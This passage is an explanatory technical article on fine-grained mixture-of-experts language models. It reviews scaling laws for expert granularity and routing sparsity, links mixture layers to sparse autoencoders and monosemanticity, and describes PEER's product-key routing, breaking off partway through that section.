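# Fine-grained mixture-of-experts: do efficiency and monosemanticity call for the same design?

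## What are fine-grained experts, and why might they be easier to read?

A mixture-of-experts language model is a neural network that contains many subnetworks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each piece of text. In a fine-grained mixture, the experts are especially small and numerous. A layer may have a hundred or more, and some research designs have hundreds of thousands. Engineers adopted mixtures to get better predictions from the same amount of computation. Mixtures also interest interpretability researchers, who study what the internal parts of a neural network do, because a part that runs only on a narrow range of text may have one recognisable function.

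These models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. In each block, attention moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward layer processes each token separately. The mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward layer.

### From one wide layer to many experts

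A feed-forward layer takes a token's vector $x$, of dimension $d$, expands it into a wide hidden layer of neurons, and shrinks the result back to $d$ numbers. Each neuron has two sets of weights. The weights $k_i$ fix what the neuron responds to: the layer multiplies $x$ by $k_i$ and applies a simple non-linear function $f$, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The result, $m_i$, is the neuron's activation. The weights $v_i$ form the vector that the neuron adds to the output, in proportion to its activation. Liu, Dettmers and colleagues (2023), in *Towards A Unified View of Sparse Feed-Forward Network*, write the whole layer as a sum over neurons:

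$$y = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i = \sum_i m_i v_i$$

A feed-forward layer conventionally has $4d$ neurons, and an ordinary, "dense" model uses all of them for every token. Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer block's parameters, so they are the obvious place to save computation.

A mixture layer has $N$ separate feed-forward networks in place of the one. A router, usually a single matrix of learned weights, gives every expert a score for the token at hand. The layer keeps only the highest $N_A$ scores (this is "top-k" selection), turns them into positive weights, runs those experts and adds up their outputs:

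$$y = \sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j\, u_j(x)$$

Here $u_j(x)$ is the output of expert $j$, and $g_j$ is its router weight, which is zero for every expert that isn't selected. Training usually includes an extra term that spreads tokens over the experts, since otherwise the router may send nearly all tokens to a few of them.

A mixture therefore has two sizes. Its total parameters are all the weights in the model, and its active parameters are the weights that one token uses. *SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model with 48 layers. Each layer has 128 experts and runs 8 of them per token. The model has about 30 billion total parameters and about 3 billion active ones, hence the "30B-A3B" in its name. Experts in such models are generally slightly more complex than the formula above. Each expert multiplies the input by two matrices, passes one result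 through a smooth non-linear function, and then multiplies the two results element by element. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) defines a "neuron" as one element of that product.

### Expert size and routing sparsity are separate choices

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, introduced a number for how finely a designer cuts the experts. Granularity is the width of a reference feed-forward layer divided by the width of one expert:

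$$G = \frac{d_{\text{ff}}}{d_{\text{expert}}}$$

At granularity $G$, each token goes to $G$ experts, so the number of active parameters stays the same as the experts shrink. The expansion rate $E$ is the ratio of the mixture layer's parameters to those of the reference layer, so the number of experts is $G \times E$.

Routing sparsity is the number of experts a token uses divided by the number available, $N_A/N$. A smaller ratio means sparser routing. In the scheme of Krajewski and colleagues, the ratio is $G/(G \times E)$, or $1/E$, so granularity cancels out. A designer can therefore make experts eight times smaller without making the routing sparser. The table shows this for a reference layer of 8,192 neurons.

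| Experts used | Neurons per expert | Granularity | Routing sparsity | Neurons run per token | Neurons in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | 4,096 | 2 | 0.25 | 8,192 | 32,768 |
| 16 of 64 | 512 | 16 | 0.25 | 8,192 | 32,768 |
| 2 of 32 | 4,096 | 2 | 0.0625 | 8,192 | 131,072 |
| 16 of 256 | 512 | 16 | 0.0625 | 8,192 | 131,072 |

Going from 2 of 8 experts to 16 of 64 smaller ones keeps the layer's total and active parameter counts the same, apart from a slightly larger router, but gives the router many more combinations to choose from. There are 28 ways to pick 2 experts from 8, and about 490 trillion ways to pick 16 from 64. Krajewski and colleagues describe the benefit as a more precise mapping between experts and tokens, and they found that it lowers the loss, the model's average prediction error. Going from 16 of 64 to 16 of 256 keeps the experts the same size and quadruples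 the number available to the router.

Real models often differ in both the size of their experts and the fraction they use for each token. Mixtral-8x7B uses 2 of 8 large experts and Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of 128 small ones, so comparing these two models alone can't show which difference mattered.

An expert can be as small as a single neuron. Liu and colleagues point out that the convention of making each expert as large as a whole feed-forward layer came from how people derived the method, and that the math doesn't require it. PEER uses about a million single-neuron experts, and Monet, which was designed for interpretability, has 262,144 experts in each layer.

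### Why neurons are hard to read

If each neuron responded to one concept, a researcher could interpret a layer by listing the concept for each neuron. Some neurons do respond to one concept and are called monosemantic, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

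One explanation starts from features, which are properties of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in German". Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in the space of activations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) did much to establish this vocabulary in *Toy Models of Superposition*, though they acknowledge that they have no satisfactory definition of a feature. They hypothesize that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which they call superposition.

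Suppose, for example, that a network has to store two features, A and B, with strengths $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1, in a single hidden number $h$. It can store $h = a - b$ and read the features back as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$. When only A is present, at 0.8, $h$ is 0.8 and the readings are correctly 0.8 and 0. When only B is present, at 0.5, $h$ is −0.5 and the readings are again correct. When both are present at those strengths, $h$ is 0.3 and both readings are wrong. But if each feature appears independently on one token in a hundred, both appear together on only one in ten thousand, so the network saves a dimension and rarely misreads the features. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data and saw this arrangement appear as they made the features rarer. When the features were always present, the networks kept only the most important ones and gave each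 its own dimension.

Superposition and polysemanticity are different, though many discussions conflate them. Superposition is overlap between feature directions. A neuron is monosemantic when a feature direction lines up with it. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, note that features can be at right angles to one another, with no interference, and still not line up with the neurons, so that each neuron responds to several features. They use "more monosemantic" to mean only that an expert has less superposition.

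### Sparse autoencoders

The standard remedy leaves the model alone and adds a second network. A sparse autoencoder trains on a finished model's activations and learns to rewrite each one as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. In the version of Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, an encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list of coefficients $c$, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

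$$c = \text{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{T}c = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

The vectors $f_i$, which are the rows of $M$, are the dictionary. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises the sum of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of this penalty. Bricken and colleagues applied a similar network to a layer of only 512 neurons. They trained it on 8 billion activation vectors and tried dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

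The resulting features are easier to interpret than neurons, though not uniformly. To score a feature, Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe the texts that activate it, then use only that description to predict the feature's activation on other texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. On average, their features scored higher than the alternatives in early layers, but the advantage had nearly disappeared by the last layer. The first five features in one of their dictionaries scored between −0.11 and 0.57. The method also requires an additional training run for every layer studied, which is one reason to ask whether a model could have readable units from the start.

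### A mixture layer is one very wide layer

The link between mixtures and sparse autoencoders is a piece of algebra. Each expert is a small feed-forward layer with, say, $D$ neurons, so its output is itself a sum over neurons. Putting that sum into the formula for the mixture gives

$$y = \sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j \sum_{i=1}^{D} m_i^{(j)} v_i^{(j)} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \sum_{i=1}^{D} \left( g_j\, m_i^{(j)} \right) v_i^{(j)}$$

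The double sum runs over every neuron of every expert. Number these neurons from 1 to $ND$, and write $z_l$ for the activation of neuron $l$ times its expert's router weight. Then

$$y = \sum_{l=1}^{ND} z_l\, v_l$$

This is exactly equivalent to a single feed-forward layer with $ND$ neurons. When an expert's router weight is zero, all $D$ of its entries in $z$ are zero too. The layer with 16 of 256 experts in the table is therefore equivalent to one layer of 131,072 neurons, of which at most 8,192 are non-zero for any token. Liu and colleagues derived this equivalence to compare efficient architectures. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) used it as the reason to expect readable neurons from a mixture, and based a design called MoE-X on it.

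A fine-grained mixture-of-experts layer resembles the decoder of a sparse autoencoder, $\hat{x} = \sum_i c_i f_i$. Both multiply a large dictionary of vectors by a long list of coefficients, most of which are zero. The 131,072 neurons in the example match the size of the largest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues tried.

However, the algebra doesn't establish anything about meaning, and the two lists get their zeros in different ways. An autoencoder's coefficients go to zero individually. In a mixture, the router switches neurons off in blocks of $D$, and nearly every neuron inside a selected expert may be non-zero, because the smooth activation functions in common use rarely give exactly zero. Smaller experts mean smaller blocks, and with one neuron per expert the router picks neurons individually. But granularity alone adds no zeros, since selecting 16 of 64 small experts leaves a quarter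 of the neurons running, just as selecting 2 of 8 large ones does. The training goals also differ, because the autoencoder's loss explicitly penalizes its coefficients, while a mixture's router is trained only to help predict the next token and to balance the load.

To measure how autoencoder features line up with experts, Zhuo and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with $2^{20}$ features (about a million) on the outputs of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. A layer's output is a weighted sum over experts, so the input to each feature splits exactly into one contribution per expert plus a constant. They counted an expert as dominating a feature if it supplied at least a fifth of the positive contributions, averaged over a large body of text. Between 57% and 62% of features had exactly one dominating expert, and at least 85% had one or two. Uneven router weights do not explain this concentration,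 because in layer 30 the expert with the largest weight had on average 23% of the total weight, while the largest contributor to a feature supplied 51%.

So features do tend to belong to particular experts, but a million features spread over 128 experts is an average of about 8,000 each. In layer 30, the features that one expert dominates are mainly about Java and Android code, and those that another dominates are mainly about front-end web code. These themes are coherent, but each covers thousands of finer distinctions, so an expert of this size is far from monosemantic in the sense that people use for neurons.

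*Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025) presents experiments supporting the hypothesis that the middle feed-forward layers of trained dense transformers already behave approximately like sparsely activating mixtures of experts. If this is right, a mixture-of-experts model makes explicit a structure that training tends to produce anyway.

### The weak claim and the strong claim

The argument that mixtures should have less superposition goes back to Elhage and colleagues, and it concerns how much computation neurons require. If a neuron responds to two unrelated features, each present on 1% of tokens, it fires on 2% of tokens. Two dedicated neurons would each fire on 1%, so the total number of firings would be the same. In a dense model, this replacement doubles the computation because the model computes every neuron for every token. In a model that computed only the neurons that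 fire, the replacement would add no computation and would remove the interference between the features. Mixtures go part of the way, since they skip neurons, but only in whole blocks. Superposition exploits the gap between how often neurons run and how often features occur, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that "MoE eats that same gap". They thought computing only the neurons that fire was too optimistic as a description of any real model, and they offered mixtures as an example of a possible route to less superposition without endorsing it.

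This has led to two claims. The weak claim is that efficiency and readability are compatible, meaning that a mixture can be easier to read than a dense model without predicting worse for the same compute. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest this based on experiments with toy models. A single design that achieved both would establish the claim, even if it needed special parts.

The strong claim is that the same sparsity lowers the loss and makes units monosemantic. Herbst and colleagues come closest to stating it. They write that the industry is moving towards more experts in total and fewer active per token to improve performance, and that this shift is also making models more monosemantic. If so, ordinary engineering makes models easier to interpret without anyone having to design for it.

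Bricken and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2022 paper, came to doubt that any architecture could make a model fully monosemantic. They had trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which made superposition impossible, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a toy model that has four equally common features, A to D, each followed by a different token, and one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, for a loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.8. If the neuron is polysemantic and fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a lower loss of $\ln 2$, about 0.7.

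The example depends on having fewer neurons than features. If each of the four features had its own neuron, the loss would be zero and sharing neurons would gain nothing. A very wide layer comes closer to this, but language has a long tail of rare features, and it seems unlikely that any practical width would cover them all. The objection is therefore an argument against complete monosemanticity, and a mixture could still be easier to read than a dense model.

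Yang and colleagues raise a more direct problem for the strong claim. They argue that ordinary mixtures fall short on readability because activations inside each expert are dense and the router is trained only for performance. Their model, MoE-X, therefore uses ReLU experts, which produce many exact zeros, and a router that favours the experts with the fewest active neurons. Both changes increase activation sparsity, the share of individual neurons at zero, which can vary while granularity and routing sparsity stay fixed. If readable neurons require such changes, the strong claim is false, though the weak claim can still be true.

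## Does making experts smaller improve a model for the same compute?

Smaller experts lower the loss for the same compute, but only up to a point. The gain diminishes as the experts get smaller and eventually reverses, either because the router uses too much compute or because the loss itself starts to rise. The strong claim depends on this result, because if smaller experts didn't lower the loss, engineers seeking efficiency would have no reason to build the finely divided models that interpretability researchers want.

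The evidence comes from scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's final loss from its size. Researchers fit them to the final losses of many trained models of different sizes. They measure compute in FLOPs (floating-point operations, such as an addition or multiplication).

### The granularity law of 2024

Krajewski and colleagues built on a formula for dense models that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, often called the Chinchilla law:

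$$\mathcal{L}(N,D) = c + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters (not of experts) and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The constant $c$ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite data.

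To account for granularity, they trained over 100 models at granularities of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The models had 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters and were trained on 16 to 130 billion tokens. They kept the expansion rate at 64, so routing sparsity stayed at 1/64 and only the size of the experts changed.

At any one granularity, the loss followed the Chinchilla form. At any one model size and dataset size, it fell as a power of $G$ towards a constant. Granularity therefore had to enter through the constants of the Chinchilla law, and they ruled out most of these. The constant $c$ describes the text, so it can't depend on the architecture. Training on 65 billion tokens instead of 16 billion helped about equally at every granularity, so the data term stays as it is. They assumed that $\alpha$ doesn't change either. That leaves $a$, which they replaced with a quantity that falls as $G$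 grows:

$$\mathcal{L} = c + \frac{a_G}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}, \qquad \text{where } a_G = \frac{g}{G^{\gamma}} + a$$

The fitted constants are $c = 0.47$, $g = 2.1$, $\gamma = 0.58$, $a = 18.1$, $\alpha = 0.115$, $b = 30.8$ and $\beta = 0.147$.

Later papers disagree about what $N$ means. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, call it the number of active parameters in an appendix, but a table in the same appendix lists it as total model size. Krajewski and colleagues define it as the total number of parameters, excluding the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into vectors), and their own predictions confirm this. They list a loss of 2.491 for a model with 1 billion active parameters, 28.9 billion training tokens and $G = 16$. Their formula gives 3.07 if $N$ is the number of active parameters and 2.47 if $N$ is the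 total, about 43 billion. Rounding in the published constants can account for the difference between 2.47 and 2.491.

The table applies the law to this model at other granularities. The last column shows how many times more parameters a model with $G = 1$ would need to reach the same loss on the same data.

| Granularity | $g/G^{\gamma} + a$ | Predicted loss | Equivalent size at $G = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
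| 1 | 20.20 | 2.572 | 1.0× |
| 4 | 19.04 | 2.502 | 1.7× |
| 16 | 18.52 | 2.471 | 2.1× |
| Unlimited | 18.10 | 2.446 | 2.6× |

Increasing granularity from 1 to 4 lowers the loss by 0.07, and a further increase to 16 lowers the loss by another 0.03. Together, these reductions are 80% of the maximum possible from increasing granularity.

The constant $a$ sets this floor. Without it, the penalty for a finite model would vanish as granularity grew without limit, so a small model with tiny enough experts would predict text as well as an infinitely large one. Krajewski and colleagues kept $a$ in the formula because they thought it unlikely that a mixture could beat a dense model with the same total parameters, all of them active. No run above $G = 16$ went into the fit, so the floor rests partly on that judgement.

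They also fitted the law to runs with an expansion rate of 16. In this fit, unlimited granularity would help as much as making the model 1.6 times larger, compared with 2.6 times at the sparser setting. Smaller experts may therefore help more when routing is sparser, though this second fit rests on fewer and shorter runs.

### Routing cost

The law compares models after the same number of training tokens and leaves out the cost of the router. This router scores every expert for every token, so its cost grows with the number of experts, $G \times E$. Krajewski and colleagues estimate the training compute as

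$$F = (12\,d^2 c_f + d\,E\,G\,c_r) \cdot D \cdot n_{\text{blocks}}$$

where $d$ is the dimension of a token's vector, $c_f = 6$ is the number of FLOPs per active parameter, and $c_r = 14$ is the corresponding number for the router. Dividing the second term by the first gives the router's cost relative to the rest of the block, $14EG/72d$. The cost rises in proportion to granularity but falls as the model gets wider.

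In one small model, with $d = 384$ and $E = 64$, routing adds about 26% to the compute at $G = 8$ and 52% at $G = 16$, but going from 8 to 16 reduces the part of the loss due to finite model size by only about 1%. When this model's training loss was compared against GPU hours, $G = 8$ was the best setting and $G = 16$ did worse. In a model with $d = 4{,}096$, routing at $G = 16$ would add only about 5% to the compute.

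The best granularity therefore grows with the model. They minimised the predicted loss for a given compute budget and obtained $G = 8$ for a model with 100 million active parameters, 16 for 1 billion, 32 for 7 billion and 64 for 300 billion. The largest model they trained had 85 million active parameters, so only the first of these values is for a model close to that size. When they tried $G = 64$ on a model with $d = 256$, its performance declined. Each layer of that model would have 4,096 experts and about a million router weights, twice the number of expert weights that a token uses.

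### Where later studies put the optimum

Two larger studies from 2025 found that the loss itself starts to rise when experts become too small. They measure granularity differently, so the figures below are converted to the 2024 definition.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models at Ant Group. To test granularity, they compared models trained with the same amount of compute, keeping routing sparsity fixed while increasing the number of experts from 64 to 512 and making each expert proportionally smaller. At every compute budget, loss fell and then rose as granularity increased, reaching its minimum at a granularity of 16 to 24. The paper reports this range as 8 to 12 because it measures expert width against a reference layer half as wide as the one used here.

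Zhao and colleagues, at Tencent, ran 446 experiments and fitted one formula to five quantities: total parameters $N$, active parameters $N_a$, training tokens $D$, the number of experts used per token $K$, and the share $S$ of those that are shared experts, which run on every token:

$$\mathcal{L} = \epsilon + bD^{-\beta} + aN^{-\alpha} + cN_a^{-\alpha} + \left(eK + \frac{f}{K} + nS + mS^2\right)\left(N^{-\alpha} + qN_a^{-\alpha} + h\,N_a/N\right)$$

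The other letters are fitted constants. The first bracket describes how the layer is divided up, the second reduces the effect of that division in larger models, and the remaining terms extend the Chinchilla law with a penalty for having few active parameters. With active parameters fixed, a larger $K$ means smaller experts. The loss is lowest where $e = f/K^2$, and the fitted values $e = 0.158$ and $f = 7.24$ give $K \approx 6.8$. In the paper's typical models, seven active experts correspond to a granularity of about 8.

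Zhao and colleagues present as a finding that this optimum does not depend on model size. The result comes partly from the formula, in which $K$ appears only in the first bracket and no choice of constants could make the best $K$ depend on size.

| Study | Granularities tested | Lowest loss at |
|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | 1 to 16 | 16, before routing cost |
| Tian and colleagues | 4 to 32 | 16 to 24 |
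| Zhao and colleagues | roughly 1 to 23 | about 8 |

Krajewski et al. and Zhao et al. both found that replacing one large expert with about eight smaller ones lowers the loss, and they roughly agree on how much. For a model with 500 million total parameters, 9% of them active, going from one active expert to seven lowers the predicted loss by 0.08 under the 2024 law from Krajewski et al. (with the constants for an expansion rate of 16) and by 0.07 under the formula from Zhao et al.

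Krajewski and Tian disagree less than they seem to. Tian and colleagues contrast their U-shaped curve with the steady improvement in Krajewski's 2024 scaling law, but Krajewski's runs stopped at a granularity of 16, where Tian's optimal range begins. Tian and colleagues also point to the earlier group's use of the same learning rate in every run and to the sparser routing in its models.

The routing method is another possible cause. Tian and colleagues found that the optimal expert size increases when the router spreads tokens unevenly. They balanced the load with an extra loss term, whereas Krajewski and colleagues used expert choice, in which each expert picks its tokens, so the load is always balanced. The upturn may therefore come more from the difficulty of training a router over many experts than from any limit on small experts themselves.

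The gap between an optimum of 8 and one of 16 to 24 is harder to explain. None of the three groups tuned the learning rate separately for each granularity. Tian and colleagues tuned it for each compute budget, but on a model with coarse experts. Small experts could therefore be at a disadvantage in all of these results.

The exact optimum matters little in practice because the loss curves are nearly flat around it. Zhao and colleagues calculated how far nine existing models could move from the optimum before the loss rose by 0.001. For most of them, the lower limit was about 4 or 5 active experts and the upper limit was about 9 to 11.

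Wan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, found similar tolerance for other design choices. They trained over 670 models, varying active parameters, total parameters and the network's overall shape, and found that the range of nearly optimal designs widens as compute grows. Every model used 8 of 288 experts, so the study doesn't provide an optimal granularity to compare with those from other studies.

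### Routing sparsity matters more than expert size

Tian and colleagues measured the benefit of a mixture as its efficiency leverage, the compute that a dense model needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute that the mixture needs. They fitted it with

$$EL = \hat{A}^{\,a + d\log C + \gamma(\log G')^2 + \beta\log G'}$$

where $\hat{A}$ is a slightly adjusted version of the fraction of experts in use, $C$ is the training compute, and $G'$ is half of the granularity as defined in 2024. Their fitted constants give the following values at $10^{22}$ FLOPs. (The calculation takes the logarithm of $G'$ to base 2 and that of $C$ to base 10, which reproduces the leverage they report for their recommended design.)

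| Fraction of experts used | Granularity | Efficiency leverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 24 | 2.4 |
| 1/32 | 4 | 5.3 |
| 1/32 | 24 | 7.2 |
| 1/32 | 32 | 7.2 |
| 1/32 | 64 | 6.5 |

Making the routing eight times sparser triples the leverage, while making the experts six times smaller raises it by about 40%. To test sparsity, Tian and colleagues kept the computation per token fixed and increased the number of available experts from 2 to 256. The loss fell throughout that range, and the sparsest setting, which used 0.8% of the experts, was the best at every compute budget.

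Zhao and colleagues' formula seems to contradict this, since it puts the best share of active parameters at 20% to 43%, depending on the model's size. But they fixed the total number of parameters, so sparser models did less computation per token, whereas Tian and colleagues fixed the computation and gave sparser models more parameters. Both sets of results are consistent with extra experts being useful when they add no computation. When Zhao and colleagues also accounted for the resources that active parameters use, their recommended share dropped to between 5% and 9%.

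Clark and colleagues concluded in 2022 that mixtures lose their advantage over dense models above a certain size. Krajewski and colleagues and Tian and colleagues both attribute this result to training on a fixed amount of data. Mixtures need more tokens than dense models to do well, so a large mixture trained on a fixed dataset is undertrained. Both groups find that the advantage widens when the data grows with the compute budget.

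Tian and colleagues tested their formula by training Ling-mini-beta, which uses 12 of 384 experts per token plus one shared expert and has 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active. They also trained a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The final losses differed by about 0.01, and the mixture had a slightly higher average on benchmarks (45.5 against 44.0) with about a seventh of the active parameters. It did much worse on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks (35.7 against 48.0). The test supports combining sparse routing with small experts, but it doesn't show how much the small experts contributed. FLOPs also don't measure memory, and the mixture has nearly three times as many weights to store as the dense model.

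### Why more combinations help

*The power of fine-grained experts* (Boix-Adsera and Rigollet, 2025) gives a theoretical reason for the gain, which is that a model can reuse the same small expert in several combinations. Suppose a model must cover three topics in three languages, and each expert is just large enough to handle one topic in one language. With one expert per token, the model needs nine experts, one for each pair. With two smaller experts per token, it needs only six, three for the topics and three for the languages.

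Their theorem concerns the number of possible combinations. A layer that uses $k$ of $m$ experts can choose among $\binom{m}{k}$ sets. Suppose a second layer has the same number of active parameters but far fewer combinations:

$$\binom{m'}{k'} < c\,\binom{m}{k}^{0.99}$$

Then there is a function $f$ that the first layer computes exactly and that no version $f'$ of the second layer can approximate well. The average squared error is always at least a constant fraction of the function's own average squared size:

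$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - f'(x)\rVert^2 > c\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)\rVert^2$$

The proof constructs $f$ at random. Random router weights divide the input space into regions of roughly equal probability, one for each set of experts, and random experts make the outputs differ clearly between regions. A layer with too few combinations has to use the same set of experts across many regions, so its output is wrong in most of them. DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, chooses 8 of 256 experts, which gives about 400 trillion combinations. The theorem suggests that a layer using one expert at a time would need on the order of 100 trillion experts to match it.

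The assumptions limit how far this result applies to real models. It assumes that the inputs are Gaussian or uniform in a ball, that the selected experts have equal weight, and that the dimension $d$ is large compared with $k(\log m)^2$. For experts with ReLU neurons, the number of active neurons must stay below $0.99d$, but a conventional feed-forward layer has $4d$ neurons, and the routed experts in Ling-mini-beta use more than $2d$ per token. Each expert must also be at least a constant times $\log m$ neurons wide, so the result doesn't extend to large numbers of one-neuron experts.

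The theorem also shows only that a hard function exists, not that language resembles such a function or that training would find the solution. Boix-Adsera and Rigollet partly addressed the question of training by having small "student" mixtures imitate a random "teacher" that used 8 of 16 experts. Students that used fewer than 8 experts per token failed to fit the teacher, even with 16 times as many total parameters.

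The experts in the proof are random, and the benefit comes entirely from how many different sums they can form. A layer could therefore gain all of this expressive power from experts that mean nothing individually. Fine experts look readable as well as efficient in the example of topics and languages because each one handles a single recognisable thing, which the proof doesn't require.

### DeepSeekMoE and shared experts

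Dai and colleagues introduced DeepSeekMoE in 2024, at about the same time as the granularity law. Their design raises $G$ by splitting each expert into several smaller ones. It also sets aside some experts as shared experts, which skip the router and run on every token:

$$y = \sum_{s \in \text{shared}} u_s(x) + \sum_{j \in \text{routed}} g_j\, u_j(x)$$

For example, a designer could start with 16 experts and use 2 for each token. Splitting each expert into four gives 64 smaller experts, of which each token uses 8. If one of the 64 is shared, every token uses it and the router picks 7 of the other 63. All three designs use the same amount of computation. The shared expert can hold knowledge that nearly every token needs, so the routed experts don't each have to learn it.

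Tian and colleagues report that DeepSeekMoE, with 16 billion total and 2.8 billion active parameters, performs about as well as a dense model with 7 billion parameters. Because that comparison covers the whole design, they tested shared experts separately by replacing routed experts with shared ones while keeping the number of active experts fixed. A few shared experts usually worked better than none, but many worked worse than none. The best share was about 17% of active experts at smaller compute budgets and 8% at larger ones, so they recommend a single shared expert for large models. Zhao and colleagues put the best share at 31%, but under their formula, any share from 13% to 31% keeps the loss of most models within 0.001 of the minimum.

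A shared expert lowers the loss even though it runs on every token and so can't specialise in a narrow range of text. This is slight evidence against the strong claim about readability.

### What model builders chose

The table lists the expert counts of four open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, together with Ling-mini-beta. It leaves out shared experts.

| Model | Routed experts used | Routing sparsity | Possible combinations |
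|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 1 of 16 | 6.3% | 16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 of 128 | 0.8% | 128 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6.3% | 1.4 × 10¹² |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 of 256 | 3.1% | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Ling-mini-beta | 12 of 384 | 3.1% | 1.8 × 10²² |

Seven of the nine 2025 models that Zhao and colleagues list, including GLM-4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, send each token to eight routed experts, and most of the seven add one shared expert. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models use four routed experts and no shared expert. Zhao and colleagues take the closeness of eight to their optimum of about seven as support for their law. This support is weak because their list omits Meta's Llama 4 models, which send each token to a single routed expert. Builders also have reasons other than loss to limit the number of experts. Boix-Adsera and Rigollet note that finer experts can increase traffic between GPUs.

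Experts in these models are small only compared with a full feed-forward layer. Each expert in Ling-mini-beta has 384 neurons, and the token vectors have 2,048 dimensions. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B can have at most about 5 million parameters, since 48 layers of 128 experts each have to fit into 30 billion parameters.

### The extreme of one neuron per expert

In a model with $d = 2{,}048$ and a conventional reference layer of 8,192 neurons, cutting experts down to one neuron means a granularity of 8,192. The laws give incompatible predictions for such a model. Under the 2024 law, it would capture nearly all of the possible gain from granularity, but its penalty for being finite would be only about 2% lower than at $G = 16$. With an expansion rate of 64, a standard router would have to score 524,288 experts and use about 50 times as much compute as the rest of the block. Tian and colleagues'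 formula predicts that the same model would be less than a fifth as efficient as a dense one, even at their recommended routing sparsity.

Neither prediction deserves much trust, because the smallest experts used to fit the 2024 law had 64 neurons, and Tian and colleagues tested granularities only up to 32. The estimate of routing compute is more reliable because it comes from counting operations, but it applies only to routers that score every expert. PEER's router doesn't score every expert, but the case for PEER rests partly on extrapolating the 2024 law.

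## How does PEER route to a million one-neuron experts, and what did it gain?

PEER, short for parameter efficient expert retrieval, is a mixture layer with 1,048,576 experts of one neuron each. Xu Owen He of Google DeepMind proposed it in *Mixture of A Million Experts* (2024), arguing from the granularity law that the best models should have a very large number of tiny experts. PEER selects experts using product keys, a search method that avoids scoring every expert. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2019) used the same method in a layer that looks up stored vectors and runs no experts.

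### Finding 16 experts among a million

An ordinary router stores one vector per expert, called a key, and compares the token with every key. PEER stores only two lists of 1,024 half-length vectors each, called sub-keys. An expert's full key joins one sub-key from the first list to one from the second. The 1,024 × 1,024 possible pairs form a grid, with one expert in each cell.

For each token, one search goes as follows:

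1. A small learned network turns the token's vector $x$ into a query $q$, which has the same length as a full key.
2. The layer cuts the query into two halves, $q_1$ and $q_2$.
3. It multiplies $q_1$ by every sub-key in the first list and $q_2$ by every sub-key in the second, and keeps the $k$ best from each list.
4. It pairs the survivors in every possible way, which gives $k^2$ candidate experts. A candidate's score is the sum of two numbers that step 3 has already produced:

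$$q \cdot \begin{bmatrix} c \\ c' \end{bmatrix} = q_1 \cdot c + q_2 \cdot c'$$

5. It keeps the $k$ candidates with the highest scores and turns those scores into positive weights that add up to one.

This shortcut finds the same top $k$ experts as a full search. If an expert's first sub-key is not among the $k$ best in the first list, then, ignoring ties, at least $k$ sub-keys in that list score higher. Pairing each of them with the expert's second sub-key gives at least $k$ other experts with higher totals, so the expert can't be in the top $k$. The same argument applies to the second list. Step 3 therefore keeps both sub-keys of every top-$k$ expert, and step 4 combines them.

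PEER runs eight of these searches for each token. Each search, called a head, has its own query network, but all eight share the same sub-keys and experts. With $k = 16$, one head makes 2 × 1,024 half-length comparisons and 256 additions, where a full search would make 1,048,576 full-length comparisons. Two half-length comparisons take as many multiplications as one full-length comparison, so the shortcut needs about a thousandth as many as a full search. The eight heads together select 8 × 16 = 128 experts.

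The saving has a price, because the experts' keys are no longer independent. Take four experts at the corners of a rectangle in the grid, with scores $s_{11}$, $s_{12}$, $s_{21}$ and $s_{22}$. Each score is a row number plus a column number, so

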